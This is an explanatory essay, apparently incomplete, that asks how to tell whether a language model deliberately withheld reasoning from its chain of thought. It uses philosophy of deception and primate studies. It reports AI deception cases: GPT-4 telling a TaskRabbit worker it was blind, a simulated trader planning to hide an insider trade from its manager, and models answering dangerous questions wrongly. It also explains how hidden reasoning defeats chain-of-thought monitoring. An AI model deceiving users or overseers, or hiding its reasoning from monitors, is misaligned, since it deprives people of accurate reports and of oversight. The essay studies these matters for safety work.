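# How to tell whether an AI model concealed its reasoning or never wrote it down

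## What it means to withhold reasoning, and what else leaves it unwritten

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Before answering a question, most of the strongest current models write out some working, which researchers call the chain of thought or the written reasoning. Developers read it, or have other programs read it, to check how a model reached its answer and whether it was attempting anything it shouldn't. This check is reliable only if the text is accurate and complete, and experiments have repeatedly shown that something can change a model's answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

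A model may leave out its reasoning on purpose, to hide it from a reader. It may also never have had the reasoning in a form it could write down. The output can look identical in both cases. Biologists and psychologists have faced much the same problem with monkeys, apes and small children, who sometimes fail to show what they know, and their criteria can be adapted into seven tests for language models. Any such test needs a clear list of the possibilities it is supposed to tell apart.

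### Chain of thought, answer text and activations

In the simplest case, someone gives the model a question, perhaps with an instruction such as "let's think step by step". The model writes a series of steps, called the chain of thought, and then the answer text, which is the reply meant for the user. Many products show the user only the answer text, or it and a summary of the steps.

Both texts are products of the model's computation, not the computation itself. To choose each piece of text, the model runs everything written so far through a long series of calculations, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. There are a great many of them, and nobody can read them like a sentence. Activations can hold information that affects the next word but never appears in the text. Researchers call an internal state a representation when it carries a specific piece of information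 and can affect what the model does.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a yes-or-no task of deciding whether a particular chain of thought, given in response to a question, reflects the model's internal reasoning. They acknowledge that nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so they had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models (all since superseded) by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps. The experts agreed well, scoring between 81 and 97 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. But their agreement doesn't establish that the labels are correct, because both experts could be wrong about the computation that produced the text.

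A chain of thought can also be faithful without being correct, because it can accurately record bad reasoning. In the same collection, 189 wrong answers came with a faithful chain of thought, and 185 right answers came with an unfaithful one.

About 42 percent of the unfaithful chains fell under what Shen and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps are "retroactively constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer". Nearly all the rest had steps that looked coherent but had no real causal link to the question or the answer. The more common name for post-hoc reasoning is post-hoc rationalization, which needn't be an accusation, though it sounds like one. People do this sincerely all the time. For example, someone picks a flat for the view, then explains the choice by the short commute and believes the explanation. The term describes the order of events, with the answer first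 and the reasons second, and not why the real cause was left out.

### Five explanations for one missing clue

A model answers D to a multiple-choice chemistry question. Someone runs the question again, adding only a line that says a colleague who teaches the course thinks the answer is C. Now the model answers C. Its chain of thought goes through the options, describes a problem with D, and concludes that C fits better. Neither the chain of thought nor the answer text mentions the colleague.

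A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single changed answer might be due to chance. Suppose the experimenter has run both versions of the question often enough to rule out chance, and the clue did change the answer, but the model's text never mentions it. There are at least five possible explanations for the omission.

The clue may have shifted the answer without the model ever representing it as a reason. We can call this the nudge explanation. Writing a chain of thought involves many small choices, such as which fact to bring up, how to phrase it, and whether to go back and double-check. A line that mentions C might tilt each choice slightly towards C, and these tilts add up. Suppose a toy model writes 25 sentences, each of which independently supports either C or D, and then goes with the majority. If each sentence is equally likely to support either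 answer, C wins half the time. If the clue raises the chance that a sentence supports C from 50 to 60 percent, C wins about 85 percent of the time. No single sentence looks odd, and the model has nothing to withhold because nothing inside it ever amounts to "the colleague says C, so C". "Post-hoc rationalization" would also be the wrong label, since the written steps did produce the answer, although the clue had tilted them.

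Or perhaps the model did represent the colleague's opinion as a reason for C, but in a form that its writing could not draw on. This is the unreportable-state explanation. A person can recognize a face at once without being able to say which features they recognized it by. The model might likewise have an internal state that pushes the answer towards C but cannot lead it to write anything about a colleague. To a researcher measuring activations, a model that can't report this information could look very much like one that is hiding it, because in both cases the information is present and affects the answer but is missing from the report.

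The no-use explanation is that the model could have mentioned the colleague but didn't, because doing so does nothing to solve a chemistry problem. If training rewards a model for reaching correct answers, it will tend to produce text that helps it reach them, so there is little reason to expect the clue to appear.

The omission may also be a habit. People or programs that grade answers during training may have scored replies that argue from the chemistry higher than replies that defer to a colleague. After enough of that, the model routinely leaves such deference out. If so, readers' reactions shaped the habit, but the model has no representation of what a reader will know when it answers this particular question, just as a person who says "fine, thanks" isn't calculating the effect of not describing their back pain.

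Finally, the model may have left the clue out because of how it expected a reader to react. For example, it may represent the reader as a grader who marks down answers copied from a colleague, and not mention the colleague for that reason. It would have mentioned the colleague if it had represented the grader as indifferent. Of the five cases, only this one is deliberate withholding. "Omission" is the safer word for the other four because it doesn't imply a cause.

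More than one explanation can apply to the same case. A clue might influence the early steps before the model registers it, and the model might then omit it from the later steps out of habit.

### Where the clue goes missing

In a variant of this example, the chain of thought includes the sentence "the colleague teaches this course, so C is probably right", but the answer text gives a tidy chemical argument that doesn't mention the colleague.

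This omission is far more informative, because the model has just put the clue into words and so could have reported it. That rules out the nudge and the unreportable state as explanations for the gap in the answer text. The remaining explanations are no use, habit and deliberate withholding. The two innocent ones are strong, because an answer text is a summary and leaves out most of what came before it. However, a chain of thought that only mentions the colleague in passing ("the colleague thinks C, but let me check") shows only that the model could report the clue, not that it could report how much the clue mattered.

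When the clue is missing from both texts, any of the five explanations could still be true, including those in which there was never anything to report.

The two texts also have different readers. Users read the answer text, while the chain of thought mostly matters to developers and monitoring programs. If a model withholds something from the user but writes it in the chain of thought, a developer can still find it. A chain of thought may not be addressed to anyone, but it could still deceive someone. Lying, on the traditional definition, requires an addressee, but deceiving does not, as the philosopher James Edwin Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). For example, two people who know that the FBI is tapping their phone can deceive the agents while speaking only to each other. A model that shaped its chain of thought to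 influence a monitor would be doing something similar.

### Withholding, concealing and deceiving

On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so leaving something out is not a lie, although one can deceive by staying silent. *Lying and Omissions* (2018), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Lying*, takes a broader view and allows that silence may be a lie where people can construe it as a communication. The two views are closer than they look, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that silence can sometimes stand in for a statement. Its example is Eric Meza, a prospective juror in California who failed to raise his hand in response to questions. The court took his silence as a "no", and the case ended in a perjury conviction. Similarly, if a language model is asked outright whether anything besides the chemistry influenced its answer, silence about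 the colleague would come close to a denial.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan classified deception more finely in 1977, as the encyclopedia entry explains. In positive deception, a person gains or keeps a false belief, while in negative deception, they lose a true belief or fail to gain one. Either kind can happen by commission, where the deceiver causes the result, or by omission, where the deceiver lets it happen. Hiding a section of the newspaper so that somebody won't learn of an earthquake is negative deception by commission, while simply not telling them about it is negative deception by omission.

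Many philosophers would not call that last case deception. Keeping someone from learning the capital of Estonia is different from convincing them that it is Riga. Even Chisholm and Feehan noted that Augustine and Aquinas did not count hiding the truth as deceiving. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* likewise defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing false beliefs, and distinguishes it from withholding information.

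A chain of thought that omits reasoning can easily give readers a false belief rather than just leave them uninformed. Shen and colleagues point out that many applications treat the chain as an explanation of how the model got its answer. A reader who does the same will wrongly conclude from the chemistry example that the model chose C because of the chemistry. But the reader's false belief does not establish that the model intended to mislead.

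In a 2010 book, Carson argued that withholding information can amount to deception when there is a clear expectation that a person will provide it. In his view, a tax adviser who knows of a legitimate exemption and doesn't tell the client has deceived the client. Mahon doubted that this follows in his review of the book, *Lying and Deception*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Carson allows that people can withhold information without meaning to deceive, so the client's expectation doesn't prove that the adviser intended the client to believe anything false. Mahon seems right, and his point applies even more strongly to models. The expectation that a model will mention the clue belongs to the researchers, and when the model leaves it out, they learn that the text is incomplete but don't yet know why.

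Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, distinguishes reticence from keeping a secret by a single condition. In both, one person believes something, believes that the other person doesn't believe it, and doesn't assert it. The reticent person thinks the matter isn't relevant to the current purposes of the exchange, while the secret-keeper thinks it is. Not telling a stranger on a plane about your salary is reticence, but not telling your spouse may well be keeping a secret. Under the no-use explanation, the model seems reticent in roughly this sense, because the colleague had no bearing on the task as the model represented it.

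Mahon has a further category, non-acknowledgment, for things that both parties know and neither mentions. The chemistry example doesn't quite fit it. The experimenter typed the clue into the prompt and so knows it is there, but can't tell from the text alone that the clue changed the answer. If the model withheld anything, it withheld the fact that the clue changed its answer. To do that, it would need some representation of its own susceptibility to the clue, not just of the colleague's opinion.

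Don Fallis, whose work Mahon discusses, draws the distinction closest to the one needed here. He separates intending not to mention something, because it wouldn't interest the listener, from intending that the listener not know it. A speaker with either intention stays silent, but only a speaker with the second has a reason to care whether the listener finds out some other way.

Philosophers use "concealing" in more than one sense. Thomas Nagel applied it to reticence, secrecy, non-acknowledgment and deception, whereas Mahon reserves it for a form of deception. According to Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, Jennifer Lackey holds that being deceptive towards a hearer may involve concealing information from them. For models, it helps to use the word more narrowly, to mean deliberate withholding backed by further acts that keep the reader from finding out.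 A model that leaves out the colleague because a grader would object is withholding. It is concealing if it also makes up a chemical reason to cover the gap, or denies having used the clue when asked.

### "Deliberate" without consciousness

Nearly all of these definitions rely on belief and intention, and people disagree about whether language models have either. We don't have to settle that disagreement to ask whether an omission was deliberate. Here, an omission is deliberate if it happens because of its expected effect on what a reader will know or do.

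In the chemistry example, there are two requirements. First, the model must have an internal state that carries information about the reader, for instance that the reader will mark the answer down on learning about the colleague. Second, that state must affect whether the model mentions the colleague. If the question and the clue stay the same and only the expected reaction changes, the model's tendency to mention the colleague must change too. Similarly, a chess program may avoid a move because of the reply it has calculated for the opponent, and we can say this literally without supposing that the program feels anything.

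The functional definition is less demanding than some accounts of human secrecy. Kim Lane Scheppele, whose definition Mahon examines, requires secret-keepers to have a self-conscious motive and to be able to give reasons for withholding. A model could meet the functional definition without being able to explain what it was doing.

The functional definition of "deliberate" is also stricter than one definition of lying that doesn't mention intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes David Livingstone Smith, who defines a lie as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. This definition has the advantage of not requiring consciousness, but it is too broad. An insect that looks like a leaf deprives birds of true information, and its appearance has that function because birds ate its more visible relatives, yet nothing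 in the insect represents a bird's beliefs. A habit of omission that training produced could have a function in the same way, because graders rewarded replies that withheld information from them. Smith's definition would count that habit as lying. The functional definition would count it as deliberate only if the model also represented the effect on the reader and left the clue out because of that representation.

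Deliberate withholding doesn't imply ill will either. People keep surprise parties secret, and academic journals keep their reviewers anonymous. If a model is told to keep a document confidential and leaves it out of the reply so that the user won't learn what it contains, the model is withholding deliberately and doing its job.

### Why the cause matters to developers

The remedy depends on why the reasoning is missing. If clues only nudge the model, pressing it to disclose more will do little good because it has nothing to disclose. It would be better to train the model to resist irrelevant clues, and to detect the bias by comparing its answers with and without them. If the model has an internal state it can't report, the developer needs to measure its activations. If it left out the clue because the clue was no use, an instruction to list everything that influenced the answer might be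 enough. If the omission is a habit, the developer can look for its source in what training rewarded.

Deliberate withholding is the worst case, since the chain of thought then fails as a check on the very matters the model has reason to hide. Penalizing omissions, otherwise a sensible remedy, can also backfire, because it in effect rewards the omissions that graders miss. The developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, and limits on what the model can do in the meantime. Treating an omission as deliberate when it wasn't would waste some of that effort. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because the developer goes on trusting the text.

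## Single incidents in field records of primates and in model transcripts

Much of the early evidence that monkeys and apes withhold things came from chance sightings, when researchers studying a troop for another reason recorded an animal doing something that looked sly. Claims that language models hide things have often begun the same way, with one striking transcript. Primatologists were debating how strong this kind of evidence is long before language models produced chains of thought, and most of their arguments also apply to transcripts.

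### A questionnaire to 115 primatologists

In the 1980s many primatologists had stories of deceit among their animals, but each had seen only a few cases and hesitated to publish them. Whiten and Byrne (1988) pooled these stories in *Tactical deception in primates*. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and included all 75 candidate records, even doubtful ones. They then sorted the records by what the behaviour achieved, into thirteen subclasses within five classes: concealing something, distracting another animal, giving a false impression of oneself, using a third animal as a tool, and diverting trouble onto a scapegoat.

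They defined tactical deception as an act from an animal's normal repertoire, used rarely and outside its usual context, that a familiar companion is likely to misread to the actor's advantage. Camouflage doesn't count, because an animal can't switch it on to suit the occasion. One baboon, for example, was fleeing from another when it suddenly stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator. The pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase, although the observers could find nothing there.

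A definition based on acts doesn't fit withholding well, because withholding is mostly not doing something. The psychologist Robert Mitchell pointed this out in a commentary printed with the article. A monkey that keeps quiet isn't using an honest act in a dishonest context, since the normal act is missing. Whiten and Byrne conceded the point in their reply and dropped the requirement of an honest version, along with the requirements of rarity and familiarity.

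Another commentator, Irwin Bernstein, pointed out that at any moment an animal is not doing thousands of things. An observer who expected a call and heard none therefore can't conclude that the animal suppressed it, whatever definition the observer uses. A reader who expected a sentence in a model's chain of thought and didn't find it has the same problem.

### Hiding, keeping quiet and not looking

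Whiten and Byrne divided concealment into three forms. In hiding from view, an animal keeps an object or part of itself out of another's sight. In acoustic concealment, it stays quiet when it would normally make a noise. In inhibition of attending, it avoids looking at something desirable because its gaze would lead others to notice it.

Hans Kummer reported the best-known case of hiding from view. From a cliff, he watched a resting group of hamadryas baboons. The adult male leader of such a group often doesn't tolerate a female grooming another male. Over 20 minutes, one female, still seated, shifted about two metres to a spot behind a rock about 50 centimetres high, where she began to groom a younger male. Kummer judged that the leader could see her tail, her back and the crown of her head, but not her face or arms, and that he couldn't see the younger male, who sat bent over. So the leader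 could tell where she was but probably not what she was doing. Kummer's only reason for doubting that this was an accident was that she had moved there inch by inch.

Whiten and Byrne mainly asked whether the behaviour in such a record tracked what the other animal could perceive, or whether a simpler rule centred on the actor would have produced it. Under such a rule, a female might move until she couldn't see the leader, and sometimes end up hidden from him by luck. They thought Kummer's female was doing more than this because her position matched the leader's view so closely. That inference is a little hasty, because she apparently had her back to him and so may not have been able to see him either. But she only had to turn her back to stop seeing him, so the simpler rule wouldn't explain why she took 20 minutes.

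In one of Frans de Waal's records of chimpanzees, a male was courting when an older rival came round a corner, and the male dropped his hands over his erection. A simple rule such as "put hands in front" could explain that. In another, a male called Luit sat with his back to an approaching rival, looked back and forth between the rival and his own erection, and turned round only when the erection had gone. But Luit's repeated checking suggests that he was keeping track of what the rival would see.

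Dian Fossey recorded an example of inhibition of attending in a gorilla. The gorilla was walking in a line along a narrow trail when she looked up into a tree that held a nearly hidden clump of vine. Without looking at the four animals behind her, she sat down and groomed herself intently until they had all passed out of sight. Then she climbed quickly, broke off the vine, ate it in haste and ran to catch up. If the obvious reading is right, she was allowing for the fact that others would follow her gaze. Whiten and Byrne called the record only suggestive. She waited while the others were present, but nobody noted whether she would have looked at the vine if they had been there with their backs turned, so the record can't show whether she was responding to their attention or only to their presence.

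The evidence for acoustic concealment is weaker still. Male geladas, monkeys related to baboons, call when a female grooms them, and the call carries more than 100 metres. One captive male whose group could hear but not see him suppressed this call when a female groomed him. But no record in the corpus showed an animal getting quieter or louder depending on whether another could hear it.

Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, explained that an animal's silence is poor evidence of deliberate concealment because the animal may only have learned that, in certain familiar situations, others leave it alone if it keeps quiet. Hiding from view takes more complicated manoeuvring, but even this may require only a physical grasp of lines of sight, which Bennett compared to staying downwind of prey. An omission from a chain of thought is more like silence, because it leaves nothing to study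 that is comparable to the path Kummer's baboon took.

### Luck, habit and the observer's own inferences

Even when a record is accurate, the animal may have benefited by accident. Shirley Strum reported a female baboon who edged up to a male with a freshly caught antelope, groomed him until he lolled back, then snatched the carcass and ran. Whiten and Byrne called one alternative explanation "blind opportunism". The female wanted the meat, couldn't get it, and groomed the male because that was the next thing she felt like doing. This happened to relax him, which gave her a chance to take the meat. To argue against this explanation, an observer would need signs that she had fitted her behaviour to the purpose, for instance by grooming under his chin, where it would make him loll back, or by waiting until he was sluggish.

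They also proposed computing the odds of a coincidence. If this female grooms this male's chin in one minute out of every 1,000, the chance that she would happen to be doing it at the right minute is one in 1,000.

But that figure applies to an occasion chosen in advance. If observers watched 2,000 such opportunities, they would have about an 86 percent chance of seeing at least one coincidence, and that is the one they would report. Gordon Burghardt's commentary quoted the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody notices, but if one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, it becomes an anecdote. Whiten and Byrne knew about this bias and asked observers to record the ordinary uses of a behaviour as well. Even a perfect calculation would rule out only luck, because a female who had once got meat after grooming might simply repeat what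 had worked. When respondents were asked how each tactic had arisen, they could say almost nothing.

Thomas, in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, rejected anecdotes outright because he thought an observer can never be sure of having seen enough. The baboon that stared at the horizon may have seen something, or mistaken a rock for a predator. He also objected that observers write their conclusions into their descriptions. One respondent had reported that female baboons pretend to be interested in grooming a mother when they are really interested in her infant. Thomas removed the inferences, which left a female who approaches and grooms a mother, then sniffs, touches or holds the infant.

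Whiten and Byrne replied that the worry about missed information would rule out all observational science, and experiments too, since no experimenter can be sure of having controlled every important variable. That is fair, but it doesn't address the inferences, and Thomas's rewriting is worth trying on any record. Kummer's record still describes odd behaviour after this rewriting. A baboon takes 20 minutes to move two metres, ends up where a rock stands between the leader and her hands, and starts grooming.

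This problem is worse in Fossey's record. She wrote that the gorilla "spies" the vine, and Nicholas Humphrey asked how she could have known this except from what the gorilla did later. If the gorilla hadn't yet seen the vine when she sat down, she was just grooming. Whiten and Byrne answered that the gorilla had stayed close by and then gone straight for the vine. This shows that she had noticed it before she climbed, but she could have noticed it while she groomed. Similarly, if a model omits a clue and its later text reflects that clue, the model may not have been using it when it wrote the earlier text.

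Whiten and Byrne were wary of laboratory studies of deception because long training lets a sceptic explain the results as conditioning. Cecilia Heyes objected that wild animals may also have long, unrecorded training histories. She wanted researchers to settle whether a behaviour has the marks of intention before asking where it came from, and not to let one answer decide the other. Whiten and Byrne took her to mean that an animal may learn a tactic by trial and error and later use it with full insight, and they agreed. They still preferred natural settings, because laboratory training is especially likely to teach "if this, then that" rules.

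Heyes's distinction is essential for language models. Training shapes nearly everything a model does, so tracing an omission to training can't show that it is only a habit. That depends on what the model computes when it leaves something out. Whiten and Byrne made much the same point in 1988 with an imagined computer program that seems, in conversation, to allow for what its user believes. Leaving the question of consciousness to others, they would happily credit the program with representing a mind if it computed the user's knowledge and desires, but would call it a trick if it ran through a list of rules.

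### Four levels of deception

*Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) describes four levels of deception that Mitchell had earlier distinguished. At level one the deception is fixed, as with a butterfly whose wingtips look like its predator's head, and only natural selection can change it. At level two the animal has an inborn response to what another animal does, such as an angler fish moving its lure once prey is near. Level three requires learning, as when a dog discovers that people pet it more if it limps. At level four the deceiver plans, adjusts the plan to the other's past and present behaviour, and intends to affect what the other believes.

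Levels three and four are hard to tell apart. A monkey that mates only behind rocks may understand that its rival can't see it there, or it may have learned the habit because the rival attacked it every time it mated in the open. The learned-habit explanation for a model's omission belongs at level three. Deliberate withholding, as defined here, doesn't require level four, because the model only has to omit something because of what it expects the reader to do. An animal that keeps quiet because it expects an attack would qualify even if it had no concept of the other animal's mind, but one that keeps quiet merely out of habit would not.

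Bennett argued that a better sign of insight than novelty is an animal that brings about the same result by many different movements, in response to many different cues. He called it a muddle to infer insight from novelty on the grounds that a new trick can't be a habit. If nothing in the animal's experience connects the act with its result, success is luck or a miracle, not insight. Daniel Dennett reached a similar view in his commentary. A trick that works once looks like luck and a trick repeated many times looks like habit, so the evidence of intelligence lies in how the tricks change as the victims catch on, which a single incident can't show.

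Collecting more incidents helps only in part. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, Byrne and Whiten (1992) used a larger catalogue to compare groups of species, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each group. Baboons and especially chimpanzees had disproportionately many records. Those that implied an understanding of others' intentions or beliefs came mainly from great apes, while the ability to work out what another can see was more widespread. This pattern is hard to attribute to a few overexcited observers, but it doesn't remove the weaknesses of the individual records. Byrne and Whiten had already accepted in 1988 that anecdotes are only a starting point for more systematic work.

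### The chimpanzee who hid his ammunition

A single animal can provide much better evidence if people are already watching when the behaviour begins. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, described Santino, the dominant male at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. Since 1997 he had been gathering and storing stones hours before throwing them at visitors. Critics of an earlier report had complained that nobody recorded how this started, so in 2010 the researchers observed him from the season's first visitors onwards.

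Three times that day, Santino put on an aggressive display with pieces of concrete ready, the guide moved the group back, and he gave up. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked over calmly with two pieces in his hand. He stopped to pick an apple out of the water, took a bite, and threw without warning as soon as he was in range. The next day he tried twice more with displays, and again the group backed away. After the visitors had left, he fetched a melon-sized heap of hay from indoors, and it became his first hiding place for projectiles near the visitors' area. He later came to prefer hiding projectiles, either under hay or behind logs and rocks.

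Osvath and Karvonen took precautions that the 1988 corpus mostly lacked. During direct observation, they counted a hiding only if the observer clearly saw the chimpanzee put a projectile behind or under something. Where a lump of concrete might have broken off near a log by itself, two people independently checked whether it matched the concrete around it. The record also includes his failures, and it has the kind of variety Bennett asked for, since he changed from displays to a calm approach and then to hiding places, all for the same end.

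The evidence still comes from one chimpanzee, and he may have been predicting only that visitors retreat from displays and visible stones, without any idea of what they knew. Osvath and Karvonen accept that an animal can deceive without representing anyone's false beliefs. Hiding the stones because of that prediction would still be deliberate by the definition used here. The first hay heap is the most informative event because he could not have learned it from earlier success with hay, but taken alone, it is also the event that chance could most easily explain.

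### Model transcripts and the ape-language precedent

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, has been repeating an old mistake. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as proof that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found from the videos that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. One of Nim's "sentences" ran to 16 signs and consisted almost entirely of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in various orders.

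The comparison is closest for anecdotes. In a story from 2023, OpenAI's model GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out bots. It told the worker that it was a blind person. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. The prompts and transcript weren't public, as Summerfield and colleagues point out, so readers couldn't check what hints the researcher had given. As with Fossey's gorilla, they had only an observer's summary of the event.

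Summerfield and colleagues also criticize missing controls and weak theory. In one study, models told to give wrong answers to dangerous questions gave more wrong answers. Models that simply follow instructions would do the same, but the researchers treated the result as a warning about models that hide their abilities. Many other studies give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes acts on the alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If the model is inconsistent there too, the original result seemed alarming because of its story.

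The most relevant complaint is that researchers confuse failing to mention something with deceit. In one experiment, a model working for a fictional electric-vehicle company had instructions to write positive comments on a post about the company's research. An auditor then asked it to report any unethical requests, and it didn't mention this one. The researchers called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may never have classed the request as unethical. Leaving the request out after a direct question comes close to denying it, but only if the model had judged it unethical. A simple control would be to describe the same request to the model in a neutral setting and ask whether it is unethical.

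Part of this criticism has a good answer, which depends on what an incident is supposed to prove. Measuring how often a model will deceive people in ordinary use requires controls and counts, and a vivid example is nearly useless for that. But one example can be strong evidence that a model is capable of elaborate deception, provided it is too elaborate to have come about by chance. A single clear counterexample also refutes the claim that a model never deceives its users. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can point to worst cases. They compare a single incident to a tennis player calling a good serve out, when the player may be cheating or may have made a mistake.

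They also object to describing models with words like "pretending" and "willing", arguing that a model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster without being one. That is a good reason not to read a fixed character into a scene. However, if the assistant that users normally talk to is itself a role, users need to know what that role tends to hide. Any description of deception must also say something about what the deceiver represents. The remedy is to say which internal state a word like "hide" refers to, and to test for it.

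### When the model writes down its plan to hide something

In another case that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers had a model manage a simulated stock portfolio. A manager's email said that the company was doing badly, and an employee passed on a tip that would make an illegal trade very profitable. The manager later asked the model to report what it had done. In its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote "I can't admit to acting on insider information", and planned a report that wouldn't raise suspicion. The researchers presented the case as an existence proof and made no claim about how likely such behaviour was in practice.

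A transcript like this is far better evidence of deliberate withholding than a silence is. As in the chemistry example where the chain of thought cites the colleague, a nudge or an unreportable state can't explain why the report leaves out the tip. The model also gave a reason for leaving it out, and that reason was about what the manager would suspect. If it had written "the manager only needs the figures" instead, the omission would look like ordinary summarizing.

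The transcript doesn't show whether the written plan caused the omission. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories of guilty traders hiding what they did. The model may have produced both the plan and the evasive report as parts of a familiar story, and might have written the same report without the plan. Summerfield and colleagues treat such passages as suggestive, because the chain of thought may only partly reflect the process behind the answer. To find out, a researcher could delete the plan and let the model continue, or rerun the scene with a manager known to welcome such tips. If the model freely reports the tip to that manager, the omission depended on the manager's expected reaction.

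Incidents involving models can be rerun, unlike those observed in wild baboons. Whiten and Byrne relied on anecdotes because deception was rare and hard to elicit. Nobody could repeat the 20 minutes in which Kummer watched the female baboon, this time with the leader facing the other way. Anyone who has the prompt and access to the model can run it a thousand times with one sentence changed, and with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations. Researchers therefore have much less excuse for not testing a suspicious transcript further.

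A written plan also doesn't show whether the model left anything out of its chain of thought. The simulated trader hid the tip from the manager but not from anyone reading its reasoning. The transcript doesn't show whether the trader could have kept the plan out of that text as well. If a chain of thought contains neither the influence nor a plan to hide it, the reader faces Bernstein's problem of the call that never came and can't solve it from a single transcript.

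## Experiments in which monkeys and apes withhold information

Researchers in an enclosure or a laboratory can repeat a scene with one thing changed, which Kummer could not do from his cliff. Most of them use a version of the same design. They let a low-ranking animal watch them hide food, keep a higher-ranking animal from seeing it, and then release both. If the subordinate heads straight for the food, the dominant will probably take it, so the subordinate does better to wait, or to wander elsewhere until the dominant loses interest. The researchers then vary what the dominant can see, or whether it is present.

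Emil Menzel used this method with a group of young chimpanzees in the 1970s. CARTA's *Intentional Deception*, an entry in an online reference work on human origins, reports that subordinates that knew where the food was led other subordinates to it, but led the group away from it when a dominant male was present.

An animal that doesn't go to the food may have forgotten where the food is, or may not be hungry. Its inaction counts as withholding only if the same animal, knowing the same thing, goes openly to the food in another condition. This comparison addresses Bernstein's complaint that there are always thousands of things an animal isn't doing.

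### Searching alone and searching in company

Ducoing and Thierry (2003), in *Withholding information in semifree-ranging Tonkean macaques*, tested four males from a group living in a two-acre park. Before each search, the experimenter got one monkey to watch an item being hidden. That monkey then searched either alone or with a partner. High-ranking monkeys and subordinates whose partners only slightly outranked them searched in much the same way whether alone or accompanied. With a partner present, strongly dominated subordinates changed how often they paused. They also avoided being followed, stopped when their partner watched them, or set off in the wrong direction.

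The difference between ranks is more informative than any of these tactics. If the presence of other monkeys were just a distraction, it should have distracted the high-ranking monkeys too, but only the low-ranking monkeys, which had the most to lose, changed their behaviour. However, there were only four of them, and a monkey that stops walking when a dominant monkey looks at it may just be nervous.

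*Variation in withholding of information in three monkey species* (Amici, Call and Aureli, 2009) compared spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The researchers put food either in an opaque box, which hid it from the dominant, or in a transparent box that only informed subordinates could open. With the transparent box, the subordinate withheld only how to get at the food, since the dominant could see it. Subordinates of all three species left the box alone when the dominant was nearby. Spider monkeys benefited most from this because they waited until the dominant was far away. Capuchins did well when alone at the box but lost much of the food by handling it with the dominant close by. Amici and colleagues had predicted such differences from the animals' social lives. Spider monkeys live in groups that keep splitting up and re-forming, which may make it worthwhile to wait for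 a better moment.

### The learned-habit explanation

A simple learned habit could produce the same results. Suppose that a young monkey reaches for food near a dominant, and the dominant bites it or takes the food. After this has happened often enough, the monkey stops reaching when a dominant is near. It only has to notice the dominant and hold back, without representing what the dominant has seen, knows or will do next. Yet it will take food openly when alone, leave it when in company, and become bolder as the dominant moves away, just as the spider monkeys did. Comparing how an animal behaves alone and in company can therefore rule out forgetfulness, but it can't rule out habit.

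Sometimes the simple rule is the better explanation. In *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, researchers gave macaques screens to mate behind that were opaque, transparent, or half of each. They moved the screens among six locations so that the animals couldn't just learn that one spot was safe. The rhesus macaques hardly ever used the screens. Macaques hid their mating by getting away from other monkeys rather than out of sight, which a monkey can do without any idea of what a rival sees.

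Losing food might also make an animal behave erratically, which can look like deception. One experiment with tufted capuchins included a control for this. Two boxes stood between a dominant male and a subordinate. Only the subordinate could see which box held food, and only it could open them, but the dominant could reach into a box once it was open. A subordinate trying to deceive the dominant might open the empty box first, then take the food while the dominant searched the empty one. One of the four subordinates never opened the empty box first, and another did so in 2 of 60 trials. The other two, Theta and Pigmon, did so in 9 of 57 trials and 9 of 70 trials, respectively.

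The experimenters then took the dominant away and rigged the boxes so that food sometimes dropped out of reach when the monkey lifted the lid. Theta and Pigmon lost food about as often as they had lost it to the dominant. Pigmon never opened the empty box first and Theta did so only twice, so losing food didn't explain the behaviour by itself. But deception didn't explain it very well either. When the dominant returned, Theta opened the empty box first in 5 of 50 trials and lost the food every time, while Pigmon did so once in 12 sessions. Both were also slow to open the box with the food afterwards, taking three or four seconds on average, and Theta sometimes just watched the dominant grope.

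The capuchins gave a false signal. In 1992 the primatologist Marc Hauser argued that withholding should be more common than false signalling because it is harder to detect. Other animals can check a false food call by looking for the food, but they have nothing to check when an animal stays silent. Hauser did his experiments on Cayo Santiago, an island near Puerto Rico, with rhesus monkeys, which often call when they find food. Monkeys that stayed silent and were caught with the food were more likely to be bitten, hit, chased or rolled, according to the summary in *The Evolution of Morality*, a teaching resource. Silent finders also ate less.

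In 2010 Harvard University found Hauser responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct, and in 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated and falsified data in federally funded research. Both findings concerned work later than the 1992 experiments, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on those experiments alone. If the result is right, it also supports the learned-habit explanation, because attacks on silent finders could teach a monkey when to call and when not to.

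### Food that only one chimpanzee can see
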